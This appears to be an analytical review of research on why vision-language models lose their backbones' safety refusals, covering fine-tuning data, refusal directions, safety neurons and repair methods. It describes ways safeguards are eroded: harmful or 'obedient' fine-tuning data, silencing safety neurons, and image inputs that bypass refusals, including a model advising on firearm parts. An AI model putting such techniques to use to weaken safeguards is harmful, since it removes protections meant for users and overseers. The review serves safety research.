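Liu and colleagues took their text-only figures from the tuned VLM with the image left out, although they describe them as the performance of the backbone. They report no results for the original Vicuna, so they haven't tested their claim that CMRM can restore a VLM's safety "to the level of its LLM backbone." Their results show only that CMRM restores the VLM to roughly its own text-only level, which may already be worse than Vicuna's.

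However, their figures do put an upper limit on the text-only loss. Vicuna's ASR can't be below zero, so the loss can't exceed the VLM's own ASR on text. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLSafe, that limit is 1.91 points, so nearly all of the 61.53% must be an image effect. On the jailbreak prompts the limit is 12.73 points, so the text-only loss could be zero or could exceed the image effect of 9 points.

VLSafe's prompts are openly harmful, so the low upper limit on safety loss measured there doesn't apply to disguised requests. Lee and colleagues found a far larger loss for the same pair of models on requests of that kind.

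### One study with all three measurements

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) did test the original backbones in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images in seven categories, including guns, pornography and alcohol, and had a VLM write a caption for each. They gave the captions to the backbone and the VLM, and the images to the VLM, each time with an instruction to describe the toxic content. Llama 2 judged whether the model had avoided a toxic reply. The table shows the share of inputs on which the model avoided one, averaged equally across the seven categories. A higher share is safer, so a fall in it corresponds to a rise in ASR.

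| VLM and its backbone | Backbone, caption (%) | VLM, caption (%) | VLM, image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna 7B | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen 7B | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

For each pair, the text-only loss in refusals is about 1 point, while replacing the caption with the image lowers refusals by 22 to 70 points. The backbones, especially Qwen's, refused many of these captions, so the text-only loss could have been much larger.

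This table is the best evidence that text refusals can survive the making of a VLM while image refusals fail almost completely. The task is odd, though, because declining to describe a cigarette is quite different from declining to write malware, and many users would call it over-refusal. The images also replace the captions, so the last column measures what happens when the harmful content moves from the text into a picture. I think the table shows that the two failures can occur separately, but I would not use its 1-point figure to estimate the text-only loss on harmful requests.

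Xu and colleagues trace the image failure to the layers where the model begins to favour words of apology. When they hid a caption's toxic words from the model's attention at those layers, refusals fell more than when they hid them at other layers. At the same layers, the hidden states for an image were not very similar to those for its caption.

Their remedy, text-guided alignment (TGA), adds a term to the loss during visual instruction tuning. For every layer it takes the average state of the image (I), of its caption (C) and of a loosely related text that a search has retrieved (R), and adds

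−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(−[cos(I, C) − cos(R, C)]))

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The first part pulls the image towards its caption, and the second penalises an image that is no closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. If the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.6 to the caption, raising the image's similarity from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers this term from about 0.55 to −0.20.

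A model trained this way on Mistral avoided toxic replies to 21% of the images on average, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6. Mistral itself avoided them for 34% of the captions, so TGA carried over a little under two thirds of that rate to images. Part of the gain may come from the retrieved text, which the model also receives when it answers. The search collection includes 5,000 toxic texts, and retrieving one of them with an image could give the model a written warning. Xu and colleagues tested this by training and running TGA without retrieval. The resulting model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5, though less safe than the one trained with the full method.

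### Newer models, and the same omission

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but the gap between text and images persists in much newer ones. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 972 harmful requests, each presented in text alone and in a version that combines text with an image. With the image versions, refusal rates fell from 82% to 50% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 76% to 49% for Llama 3.2 Vision, from 83% to 57% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 42% to under 1%. Two models acting as judges agreed that at least 97% of the harmful pairs expressed the same intent, so the image versions weren't simply vaguer.

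The figures for LLaVA-1.5 need some caution. Zhang and colleagues later report that, with no defence in place, it refused 25% of 772 image requests from the same benchmark (about 196), compared with under 1% of 972 (about 6) in the other test. The two tests must have differed in their prompts or scoring.

To find out whether the ability to refuse is missing or just unused, they computed a refusal direction from text by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for refused harmful ones. They then pushed harmless requests with images along this direction until the model refused them. A push of typical size made the four open models refuse between 68% and 92% of such requests. These high rates are partly built in, because they had chosen the size of the push to cause refusals. The comparisons with other directions are more informative. A push of equal size in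 the opposite direction made the models refuse at most 8% of requests, and one at right angles at most 18%. The direction learned from text therefore still controls refusals when an image is present.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned models keep their safety mechanism, but that harmful image inputs fall on the wrong side of its boundary. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They studied three models that accept text, images and audio, and found that the further an input drifts from the text region, the more the models' states for refused and answered requests overlap. On this view, the boundary itself becomes unreliable. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Zhang and colleagues had to estimate separate boundaries for text and images.

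Guo and colleagues also ran a cleaner version of the CMRM experiment. They computed the average drift from text to multimodal inputs, then removed any part of it that lay along the refusal direction:

g = g_raw − (g_raw · r / ‖r‖²) r

where r is the refusal direction. Subtracting g can't directly push a state towards refusal at the layer where it happens. Even so, it lowered ASR, and later layers moved towards refusal by themselves, more strongly for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This answers much of the worry that such corrections work only by making the model refuse everything.

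Their full method, ReGap, first makes a small correction and measures how far the state moves towards refusal, then applies a stronger correction to the inputs whose state moved most. It cut ASR on harmful images from 82% to 17% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 84% to 49% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. On a second benchmark, it cut ASR for MiniCPM-o-4.5 only from 70% to 65%.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests whose text seems harmless without the image. In its pilot test, 98.3% of replies were safe when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. In a manual review of 200 failures from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous object in 37% of cases, and in the other 63% it addressed the object but raised no concern. In one reply, it identified a firearm and then gave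 advice on swapping its parts. A backbone that still refused every harmful text request after tuning might well fail in the same way, because the text of these requests contains nothing harmful.

All three papers from 2026 start from finished multimodal models, and none of their main experiments includes the original backbone. Their finding that text safety persists means that the tuned model still refuses some harmful text, which could be true even if tuning greatly weakened its safety on text-only requests. Zhang and colleagues built their refusal direction from the requests that each model still refused, so a model that had lost half its refusals in tuning could easily pass their test. LLaVA-1.5 passed it while refusing only 42% of the harmful text requests.

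### Which remedies could address which failure?

CMRM and ReGap subtract a shift that an image causes, so they can't repair the safety loss on text-only prompts, where there is no such shift. In the example where Vicuna's rate is 5%, a perfect correction would lower LLaVA-1.5's rate with an image from 30% to 20%, its rate on text alone, but the 15-point increase from tuning would remain.

TGA and MMAligner do change weights, so they could strengthen or weaken text refusals. But TGA compares images and captions using the representations of the model being trained, and its loss doesn't tie that model to the original backbone. Zhang and colleagues' MMAligner trains a LoRA on 200 pairs of requests to move harmful image inputs just across the refusal boundary. It raised refusals of harmful image requests to over 99%, but they fell to 83% when Zhang and colleagues then tuned the repaired models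 on 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data. Further visual instruction tuning can therefore weaken a repair to the image failure too.

Freezing the language model or merging its old weights back in is meant to reduce the loss of safety on text-only prompts. Restoring every weight would remove that loss entirely, but the language model would still receive image vectors that were absent from its safety training, so the image effect could remain. Training on safety examples that include images might reduce both. In tests by Liu and colleagues, training on one such dataset, VLGuard, cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate of unsafe replies on VLSafe with the original photographs from 61.53% to about 2% or less.

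## Is the cause harmful training data or the tuning itself?

Harmful training data and the tuning itself both seem to contribute, but the tuning is probably the larger cause. Removing the samples a safety classifier flagged in LLaVA-1.5's training data recovered between a fifth and a little over half of the lost refusals in most tests. With a different backbone, a large loss of refusals remained even after stricter filtering. Images don't seem to be necessary, since ordinary fine-tuning on text also weakens refusals, but no experiment has yet isolated what images add.

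### What each explanation predicts

The instruction data may include harmful requests with compliant answers, which teach the model to comply. If this is the cause, a model tuned on the same data without those samples should refuse about as often as its backbone language model. If the tuning itself is the cause, the updates make the model refuse less even when every sample is harmless, so removing the harmful samples should change little.

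A small amount of harmful data can greatly weaken a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. They gave the tuned model 330 other harmful prompts and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score, which they call the harmfulness rate, rose from 0.3% to 50% after five updates to the weights. With 100 examples, it reached 80%.

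Those updates used only harmful samples, whereas LLaVA-1.5's data are almost entirely harmless. Zong and colleagues found 247 flagged samples in a mixture of 665,000, or about one in 2,700. Stage two consists of about 5,200 updates with 128 samples each, so at most one update in 21 included a flagged sample, usually alongside 127 harmless ones. It isn't obvious that harmful data this diluted would have much effect.

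### Removing the flagged samples

Zong and colleagues found the 247 samples by running Llama-Guard over the training data. Their examples include a sexual role-play, an article insulting people who celebrate Christmas, a Serbian song about drugs, and a question about whether a person in a photograph is naked, answered "Yes". The first three look like ShareGPT chats in which ChatGPT went along with a dubious request. The photograph question probably teaches a model very little about complying with harmful requests.

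They then retrained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 without these samples. Removing so few hardly changes the length of training, so the comparison is fairly clean. The table shows how far each model's ASR exceeded Vicuna's, in percentage points, with results for the original data before the arrow and for the cleaned data after it.

| Model | Prompts | Refusal phrases | Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | AdvBench | 3.17 → 2.49 | 4.42 → 6.92 |
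| | AdvBench with extra line | 8.85 → 3.85 | 0.19 → −2.88 |
| | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 17.00 → 13.00 | 9.50 → 6.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | AdvBench | 1.74 → 1.35 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| | AdvBench with extra line | 24.42 → 13.65 | 16.76 → 4.77 |
| | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 4.50 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

On AdvBench with the extra line that pushes the model to comply, cleaning the training data reduced the 7B model's loss, measured by refusal phrases, from 8.85 points to 3.85, a recovery of about 56%. It recovered about 24% of the loss on XSTest's unsafe prompts (4 of 17 points) and about 21% on plain AdvBench. The corresponding figures for the 13B model are 44%, 78% and 22%. The 78% is the least reliable because it comes from a difference of only seven prompts.

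It's striking that one sample in 2,700 could account for half of a loss, but the Llama-Guard scores are less consistent. By that measure, cleaning made the 7B model 2.5 points worse on plain AdvBench, or about 13 requests, but safer than Vicuna when the extra line was added. Zong and colleagues report one result for each model, and a second training run with the samples in a different order might easily move the scores by a few points. The drop of 11 or 12 points for the 13B model with the extra line is harder to attribute to chance, and it appears in both sets of scores.

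Some of the recovery is also a return of general caution. The cleaned 7B model refused 17% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 9% for the original. Its d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, fell from 1.98 to 1.71, while the 13B model's rose from 2.33 to 2.48. Neither change in d′ is large, so cleaning seems mainly to have made the models slightly more likely to refuse.

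The experiment may understate the effect of harmful data, because Vicuna v1.5 may already have been trained on some of the flagged conversations through ShareGPT. Removing them from stage two wouldn't undo that earlier exposure.

### Does LoRA lose more refusals?

In tests by Zong and colleagues, LoRA preserved less of the backbone's behaviour than full fine-tuning did, even though it leaves the original weights fixed. On plain AdvBench, the 7B model had an ASR of 10.62% with LoRA and 6.45% with full fine-tuning. After cleaning, the two figures were nearly equal, at 5.96% and 5.77%.

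Their explanation is that LoRA learns more effectively from small datasets, and so learns more easily from a few harmful samples. Their results fit part of this explanation fairly well, since the removed samples do seem to be what made LoRA worse. Across two model sizes, three sets of prompts and two scorers, LoRA's excess ASR shrank noticeably or disappeared in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the 13B model on XSTest, scored by refusal phrases, where the excess fell only from 4.5 points to 4.

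It is less clear why LoRA is more sensitive to those samples. People usually train LoRA with a higher learning rate, which would give each harmful sample a larger effect. In their later safety tuning of LLaVA-1.5, for example, Zong and colleagues set the rate 20 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. The cleaning experiment can't show whether the sensitivity comes from the low-rank matrices or from the learning rate.

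Text-only experiments by Qi and colleagues give some reason to suspect that training settings may explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When they tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, using the most damaging settings they found for each method, the harmfulness rate was 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. After tuning on harmless instructions, the rates were 25.2% and 16.1%, but the LoRA run used batches of 16 samples and the full run used batches of 128. Full fine-tuning with batches of 16 gave 23.6%, about five fewer harmful responses than LoRA across 330 prompts. LoRA clearly doesn't prevent the loss of refusals, but the evidence that it is inherently worse than full fine-tuning is weak.

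### Stricter filtering and the time course

Lee and colleagues filtered more thoroughly before they tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B. They ran LLaMA-Guard 3 over the questions and answers from both stages of LLaVA's training, and a separate classifier over the images to find any that were "not safe for work". They removed a sample if either its text or its image failed. The model's average ASR on text prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

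This result is more convincing because LLaMA-Guard 3 both filtered the training data and scored the replies. If the classifier fails to detect some kind of harm, samples of that kind may stay in the training data, but replies of that kind won't raise the ASR either. The replies it counted as harmful are mostly of kinds it should have removed from the training data, so it seems unlikely that the model copied them from samples the filter missed.

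The experiment doesn't show how much the filtering helped. Lee and colleagues don't seem to report how many samples they removed, or any results for Llama 2-Chat tuned on the unfiltered data. Their Vicuna results don't show this either, because the VLM listed as their own may be the released LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on unfiltered data.

Their result shows that safety can drop a lot even when the training data contains no harmful samples that a good classifier can find. They also conclude that this kind of training inevitably reduces safety, even with clean data, but one recipe and a couple of backbones are too few to support that.

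The time course also suggests, though only weakly, that the tuning itself is the cause. ASR rose steadily over the 26 or so checkpoints that Lee and colleagues tested, as one would expect if thousands of harmless updates each did a little damage. Harmful samples scattered at random through the data would also produce a gradual rise, so the curve alone can't distinguish the two causes. It favors the tuning itself mainly because the data had already been filtered.

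Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the data fixed and varying how strongly the model trained on them. They trained Llama 2-Chat 7B for one pass through Alpaca, a set of text instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The table gives the harmfulness rate in percent, which was 0.3% before tuning.

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
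| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

The training samples were the same for every combination of batch size and learning rate, yet the rate ranges from 16% to 46%. A smaller batch means more updates in one pass, and a higher learning rate makes each update larger, so the damage generally grows with how much the weights change. Stronger training would also amplify the effect of any harmful samples left in Alpaca, so this doesn't completely rule out bad data.

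The smaller batches that Lee and colleagues used probably don't explain why they found such a large loss of safety. In the table, reducing the batch size from 128 samples to 64 at their learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, made almost no difference on Alpaca.

The harmfulness rate didn't keep rising with more passes through the same data. It was 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to overfit, which lowered the quality of its harmful answers. So harmfulness needn't keep rising throughout visual instruction tuning, although a single pass through 665,000 varied samples is quite different from five passes through 50,000.

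### What a safety classifier can miss

A cleaning experiment can remove only the harmful samples that its classifier detects. Zong and colleagues expected Llama-Guard to miss some, and other tools miss many. When Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over their 100 explicitly harmful examples, OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the other two flagged between 4% and 27%.

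If Llama-Guard were as poor as this and caught only a fifth of the harmful samples in LLaVA's data, the true number would be about 1,200, still only 0.19% of the mixture. But if removing the first 247 really did recover half of a loss, removing another thousand might recover a good part of the rest. Retraining on data filtered by several different classifiers could test this, and would not be expensive.

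Some data can also teach compliance without containing anything a classifier would detect as harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model plays an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In half of them it describes its obedience, and in the other half it declares its obedience and then does a harmless task, such as explaining gravity. No moderation tool flagged any of the ten. After five passes through them, Llama 2-Chat's harmfulness rate had risen from 0% to 72.1%. The test prompts used the same identity and form of address as the training data, so the model may have learned to comply when it sees those cues more than to comply in general.

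Hundreds of thousands of samples in LLaVA's data show an instruction followed by an answer, and very few show a refusal. The model could learn from this to follow any instruction, and filtering out harmful content would not prevent that. The tuning itself could therefore weaken refusals in at least two ways. The model may be learning to always answer, or its refusals may be fading because tuning changes the weights and nothing in the loss limits how far they move. Qi and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't choose between them.

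Filtering can also remove useful safety examples, such as a chat in which someone asks for help with a crime and ChatGPT declines. A classifier that judges the question separately from the answer might discard that chat. Lee and colleagues say only that they ran both questions and answers through the classifier, so it's unclear whether their filter kept such chats. If it discarded them, some of the safety loss they attribute to the adaptation process may come from the missing refusals.

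### Are images needed?

Tuning on text alone is enough to weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B separately on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of text instructions written by Databricks employees. They also built a VLM from the same backbone, using a CLIP vision encoder and 80,000 image samples from the original LLaVA project. All three runs used the same learning rate and batch size.

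| Training data | Samples | Updates (about) | Harmfulness rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, text | 50,000 | 390 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, text | 14,624 | 114 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct, images and text | 80,000 | 625 | 0.0 → 18.8 |

The image data did slightly more damage than Alpaca, but the difference is nine prompts out of 330, which could easily be chance. The model also trained for longer on the image data. It lost 11.5 points after little more than a hundred updates on Dolly. These results don't suggest that images are especially harmful to refusals.

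In both text runs and the image run, the tuned models also became more harmful on requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on most other topics. Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo after tuning on text. One would expect this if text and image data weaken refusals in the same way, but it may only mean that the original safety training was weakest on those topics.

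They gave the VLM each harmful request together with an image of random noise, so the 18.8% isn't a text-only figure. Liu and colleagues found that even a blank image can greatly increase the rate of unsafe replies, so the text-only loss in this run could be well below 18.8 points. In that case the image data would have done less damage than Alpaca.

Before tuning, Qi and colleagues also searched their text datasets for safety-related phrases and removed the samples they found, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to simulate a developer who takes no precautions. The original datasets would probably have weakened the model's safety training somewhat less, so the filtering makes the text runs look worse relative to the image run.

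One result does suggest that visual tuning weakens safety more than text-only tuning. When AdvBench responses were scored by checking for refusal phrases, the Alpaca-tuned model's ASR rose only from 0% to 5.2%. Zong and colleagues tested MiniGPT-v2, the VLM built on the same backbone, on the same requests without images, and its ASR reached 19%. But MiniGPT-v2 used LoRA, and its instruction data came from many sources, some of which contained harmful samples, so the images are only one of several possible reasons for the gap.

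Audio models have a similar weakness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three of them, each tuned on harmless recordings. Jailbreak success rates rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That maximum comes from recordings chosen with a proximity filter, presumably for their closeness to harmful ones, so it's more like a worst case than what an ordinary developer would see.

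Tuning the same backbone on the same instructions, with and without images, would show what the images contribute. This would be fairly easy for the 158,000 samples that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA, because GPT-4 worked from captions and object positions, which could replace each picture. If refusals on text prompts fell equally in both versions, the images would not have contributed to that drop. No such comparison seems to have been published, though one may exist.

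A second control would leave out the 40,000 ShareGPT conversations. These probably contain many of the flagged samples and most of the accidental refusals, so it's hard to predict whether removing them would make the model safer or less safe. The image run by Qi and colleagues comes closest, because its 80,000 samples are all image conversations and reasoning questions. The model still became more harmful, but there was no matching run that included ShareGPT chats, and the noise image inflates the result by an unknown amount. Without these controls, we can't say how much of LLaVA-1.5's loss of safety comes from training on images, how much from the scarcity of refusals in its data, and how much from any long round of further training.

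## What changes inside the language model?

Visual instruction tuning changes the language model's internal states a great deal, especially in the later layers, but it isn't clear which changes make the model refuse less. VLMs can still refuse when the internal signal that leads to refusal is strengthened, so the tuning has probably weakened or outweighed that signal without erasing it. This evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to have located the signal in a backbone and then looked for it in the VLM built from that backbone.

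### Forgotten or outweighed?

Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weakened safety training, though they tested neither. They prefer the explanation that the model forgets how to refuse harmful requests. They treat refusal as a separate task, which the model learned earlier and which is missing from the new data. Neural networks often get worse at an old task while they train on a new one, and nothing in the loss function for visual tuning preserves this one. The researchers also think that learning a second kind of input makes forgetting more likely.

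Pantazopoulos and colleagues' other explanation is competing objectives, a term from earlier work on jailbreaks. Training has given the model a tendency to follow instructions and a tendency to refuse harmful ones, and on a harmful request the stronger tendency determines the response. They guess that this conflict affects backbones and VLMs equally. If so, it can't explain why a VLM refuses less often than its backbone, though it could if visual tuning strengthens the tendency to follow instructions.

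If tuning makes the model forget how to refuse, other skills missing from the tuning data should fade too, and the internal signal for refusing should become weak or distorted. If a stronger tendency to answer merely outweighs that signal, the signal should be intact and the model should be more willing to answer everything, including harmless requests that look dangerous. The XSTest results fit the second explanation fairly well, since the VLMs refused fewer harmful and harmless prompts, and d′, which measures how well they distinguish the two, hardly changed.

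We can check roughly whether a general increase in willingness is enough. Let m be the strength of the tendency to refuse a prompt minus the strength of the tendency to answer it, and suppose that

P(refuse) = σ(m)

where σ is the logistic function. On SORRY-Bench, Llama 2-Chat's ASR of 6.5% corresponds to an m of 2.67, and its VLM's 26.2% to an m of 1.04, a fall of 1.63. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, Llama 2-Chat started at 10.9%, or an m of 2.10. The same fall would leave m at 0.47 and raise the ASR to about 38%, but Lee and colleagues measured 58.1%. A uniform shift would therefore account for about 28 of the 47 points. This is only a rough estimate, because it treats every prompt in a benchmark as equally hard and every reply not judged harmful as a refusal. Still, disguised requests seem to suffer from something more, perhaps a weaker ability to notice the harm behind a role-play.

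Detecting harm and refusing may be separate steps in a language model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a harmfulness direction, which is the average hidden state at the end of harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Shifting the hidden states of harmless instructions along this direction at layer 9 of a Llama 3 model produced refusals 94% of the time. Shifting them along a separate refusal direction at layer 11 produced refusals every time. Visual tuning could therefore damage the model's detection of harm, its tendency to refuse once it detects harm, or both. Any of these would raise the attack success rate (ASR).

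### Comparing the two models layer by layer

Lee and colleagues looked inside Llama 2-Chat 7B and the VLM they had built from it. Every 400 updates during visual tuning, they gave harmful questions to both models and recorded the hidden state at the last position in each of the 32 layers. The last position can draw on all the text before it, so its state serves as a summary of what the layer has computed. They then compared the two models' states at each layer with cosine similarity:

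similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a is the backbone's state and b is the VLM's. Identical directions give 1 and right angles give 0.

The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 (nearly 80 degrees) in the deepest layers. It also fell as training went on, although in layers 6 to 14 it had already dropped noticeably by the early stage.

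Lee and colleagues singled out those layers because of *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), in which Shen Li and three co-authors argue that certain layers matter most for recognising and declining malicious requests. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, these are layers 6 to 14. Because their states changed so much, Lee and colleagues suggest that visual tuning disrupts them and so lowers safety, though they say the question needs more investigation.

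### Did damage to the safety layers cause the loss?

The similarity curve alone can't show that the change in the safety layers weakened refusals. The deepest layers changed far more, so if a larger change meant a larger effect on refusals, the deepest layers would be the most likely cause.

Nor does the curve show where the weights changed. Each layer of the model adds its own output to the state it receives:

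hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

where fₗ is the layer's computation. If tuning changed only layer 6, the altered state would pass to every later layer, and similarity could be low at layer 30 even though layer 30's weights were the same as before. Small changes spread evenly over all the layers could also produce a curve that starts near 1 and keeps falling. Lee and colleagues describe their result as showing that tuning "significantly alters weights" in the safety layers, but they measured hidden states.

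The measurement also lacks a baseline, because it uses only harmful questions. If the similarity falls just as far on harmless questions, such as ones about cooking, the 0.5 has little to do with safety. Llama 2-Chat after ordinary tuning on text would be a second useful baseline.

It is also not entirely clear when they recorded the states. Their appendix describes putting questions into the models and reading the state at the last position, but the main text refers to outputs generated in response to the questions. If they read the state at the end of the reply, a model that had just refused to write malicious code would be in a different state from one that had just written it, and the lost refusals would partly explain the low similarity.

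Lee and colleagues tested the claim by freezing layers 6 to 14 during visual tuning, freezing other layers in separate runs, and comparing the refusals that survived. The loss of refusals shrank only when they froze the safety layers. This intervention is much better evidence for the claim than the curve.

Another test, which needs no retraining, would be to run a harmful prompt through both the backbone and the VLM, copy the backbone's hidden states at layer 14 into the VLM, and let the VLM's remaining layers finish the reply. If this restored refusals, the damage would lie mostly in layers 0 to 14. If it didn't, either the damage would lie in the later layers or those layers would have changed too much to use the backbone's states.

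### Do safety tuning and visual tuning conflict?

In a second comparison, Lee and colleagues further trained two copies of the finished VLM. They trained one on VLGuard, whose images come with instructions and safe answers, and the other on WildVision-Chat-46k, a set of ordinary conversations about images. They then gave harmful text requests to all three models and compared each copy's hidden states with those of the VLM it started from.

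The chat-tuned copy's states stayed close to the original's at every layer, while the safety-tuned copy's states drifted away, particularly in the higher layers, where the similarity fell to nearly 0.7. Lee and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of training works poorly because their objectives are divergent.

A simpler explanation for the different amounts of movement is that the VLM had already trained on many image conversations, so more of them gave it little new to learn, while the safe answers in VLGuard were mostly new. The test prompts were also harmful requests, which are the prompts safety training is supposed to affect. Tuning a copy on an unfamiliar but harmless subject, such as legal documents, would show how much of the movement comes from new data alone.

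The method also can't detect a conflict, because it measures how far each copy moved and ignores the direction. Suppose the original state is (1, 0), the chat-tuned state is (1, 0.1) and the safety-tuned state is (1, 1). The similarities to the original are 0.995 and 0.71, much like the pattern Lee and colleagues found, yet both copies moved in the same direction. A better measure would be

cos(h_safety − h_start, h_chat − h_start)

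which is negative if the two kinds of training push the state in opposing directions and near zero if they are unrelated. Comparing the weight updates that the two datasets call for would be more direct still.

Distance is a poor guide to behaviour. The original visual tuning lowered similarity to 0.2 and raised the average ASR on text by 44 points. The later safety tuning lowered similarity only to about 0.7 but reduced the ASR by almost 54 points. In the Vicuna version of the experiment, extra chat tuning left the ASR on text almost unchanged, at 57.6% compared with 58.7%. The experiment therefore shows that the two datasets affect responses to harmful prompts differently, but it leaves open whether their objectives conflict.

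### Why do other abilities survive?

Llama 2-Chat's average on language benchmarks didn't change, even though visual tuning moved its hidden states a long way. The table gives Lee and colleagues' score for each benchmark, as accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual knowledge | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| BBH | A mix of hard tasks | 42.6 | 40.6 |
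| HellaSwag | Common sense | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| XNLI | Inference in many languages | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| XWinograd | Common sense in many languages | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Average | | 51.4 | 51.4 |

Four scores fell and three rose, none by more than 3 points. Forgetting partly explains why refusal weakened more than the abilities these scores measure. Answering questions about pictures takes reading, factual knowledge and common sense, so the tuning keeps exercising those abilities but rarely exercises refusal.

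But that can't be the whole explanation. LLaVA's data seem to contain very few school maths problems, yet the model's GSM8K score fell by only 1.5 points. One difference is that nearly every sample trains the model to answer rather than refuse, while nothing in the data trains it to get maths wrong. This suggests that a learned tendency to answer partly outweighs refusals, though Llama 2-Chat was poor at maths to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

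Refusal is also unusually fragile. A reply usually becomes a refusal or an answer within its first few words, so a modest change in the relative probability of the two can reverse the whole reply. A similar change may not affect factual recall, such as naming the capital of France, because the correct answer can remain much more likely than the alternatives.

Some other abilities also weaken, as LLaVA-1.5 7B's lower MMLU score shows. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) finds the loss mainly in tasks with exact rules about the form of the output, such as instruction following. None of the seven benchmarks focuses on such rules, so the model may have become worse at following them even though the benchmark average held steady. Refusing is similar to these tasks in that it also depends more on choosing the right kind of reply than on knowing facts.

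The same paper includes a text-only control, which is still missing for refusals. Further training on text alone did substantially less damage than training with images, so images seem to add to the damage, at least on these tasks. The proposed cause is a disturbance of the attention sink, a pattern in which the model directs much of its attention to a few positions near the start of the input. Models whose sink survived visual tuning better also kept more of their ability on the format-sensitive tasks. It would be worth testing whether they also kept more of their refusals.

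### Safety neurons

If refusals depend on a very small part of the network, they could disappear while other abilities remain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for such a part in ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion weights. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, and a safety neuron is one that helps cause refusals.

To find safety neurons, researchers first narrowed roughly a million neurons to around 2,000 candidates whose values differed between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. They then fixed each leading candidate at its average value for harmless prompts, as if the input had looked safe, and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with a refusal. A candidate counted as a safety neuron only if its effect was clearly larger than that of a comparison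 group of 300 other neurons. They ran the search three times, silencing the neurons found in earlier rounds, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

Each VLM had between 48 and 130 safety neurons for text, about one in 10,000 neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate on openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points, and in Qwen3-VL-2B the rate fell from 93% to 6%. But accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a Qwen model.

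The effect varied a lot, however. In Qwen3.5-9B the refusal rate fell by only 8 points. On text-only requests, that model stopped using stock phrases such as "I cannot" far more often than it stopped refusing, so many of its supposed safety neurons probably control wording rather than refusal.

These results show that a small change in the right place can remove most refusals and leave exam scores intact. They don't show that visual tuning makes this change, because Li and colleagues examined only finished VLMs. Their main test also leaves out most requests that VLMs have stopped refusing, because it was built from requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Six of the ten models were made by adding a vision encoder to an existing language model, so researchers could run the same search for safety neurons on those backbones. If visual tuning damages safety neurons,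 many of the backbone's safety neurons should have lost their effect in the VLM. If it only strengthens the tendency to answer, the same neurons should still respond to harmful prompts but cause fewer refusals.

Studies differ on the role of safety neurons when the input is an image. Li and colleagues found at most nine safety neurons per model for harmful pictures, and silencing them had little consistent effect on new prompts. *SafeNexus* (2026) reports a set of neurons that supports refusals across different types of input. This disagreement matters more for the image effect than for the loss of safety on text-only prompts.

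### Is the refusal signal still there?

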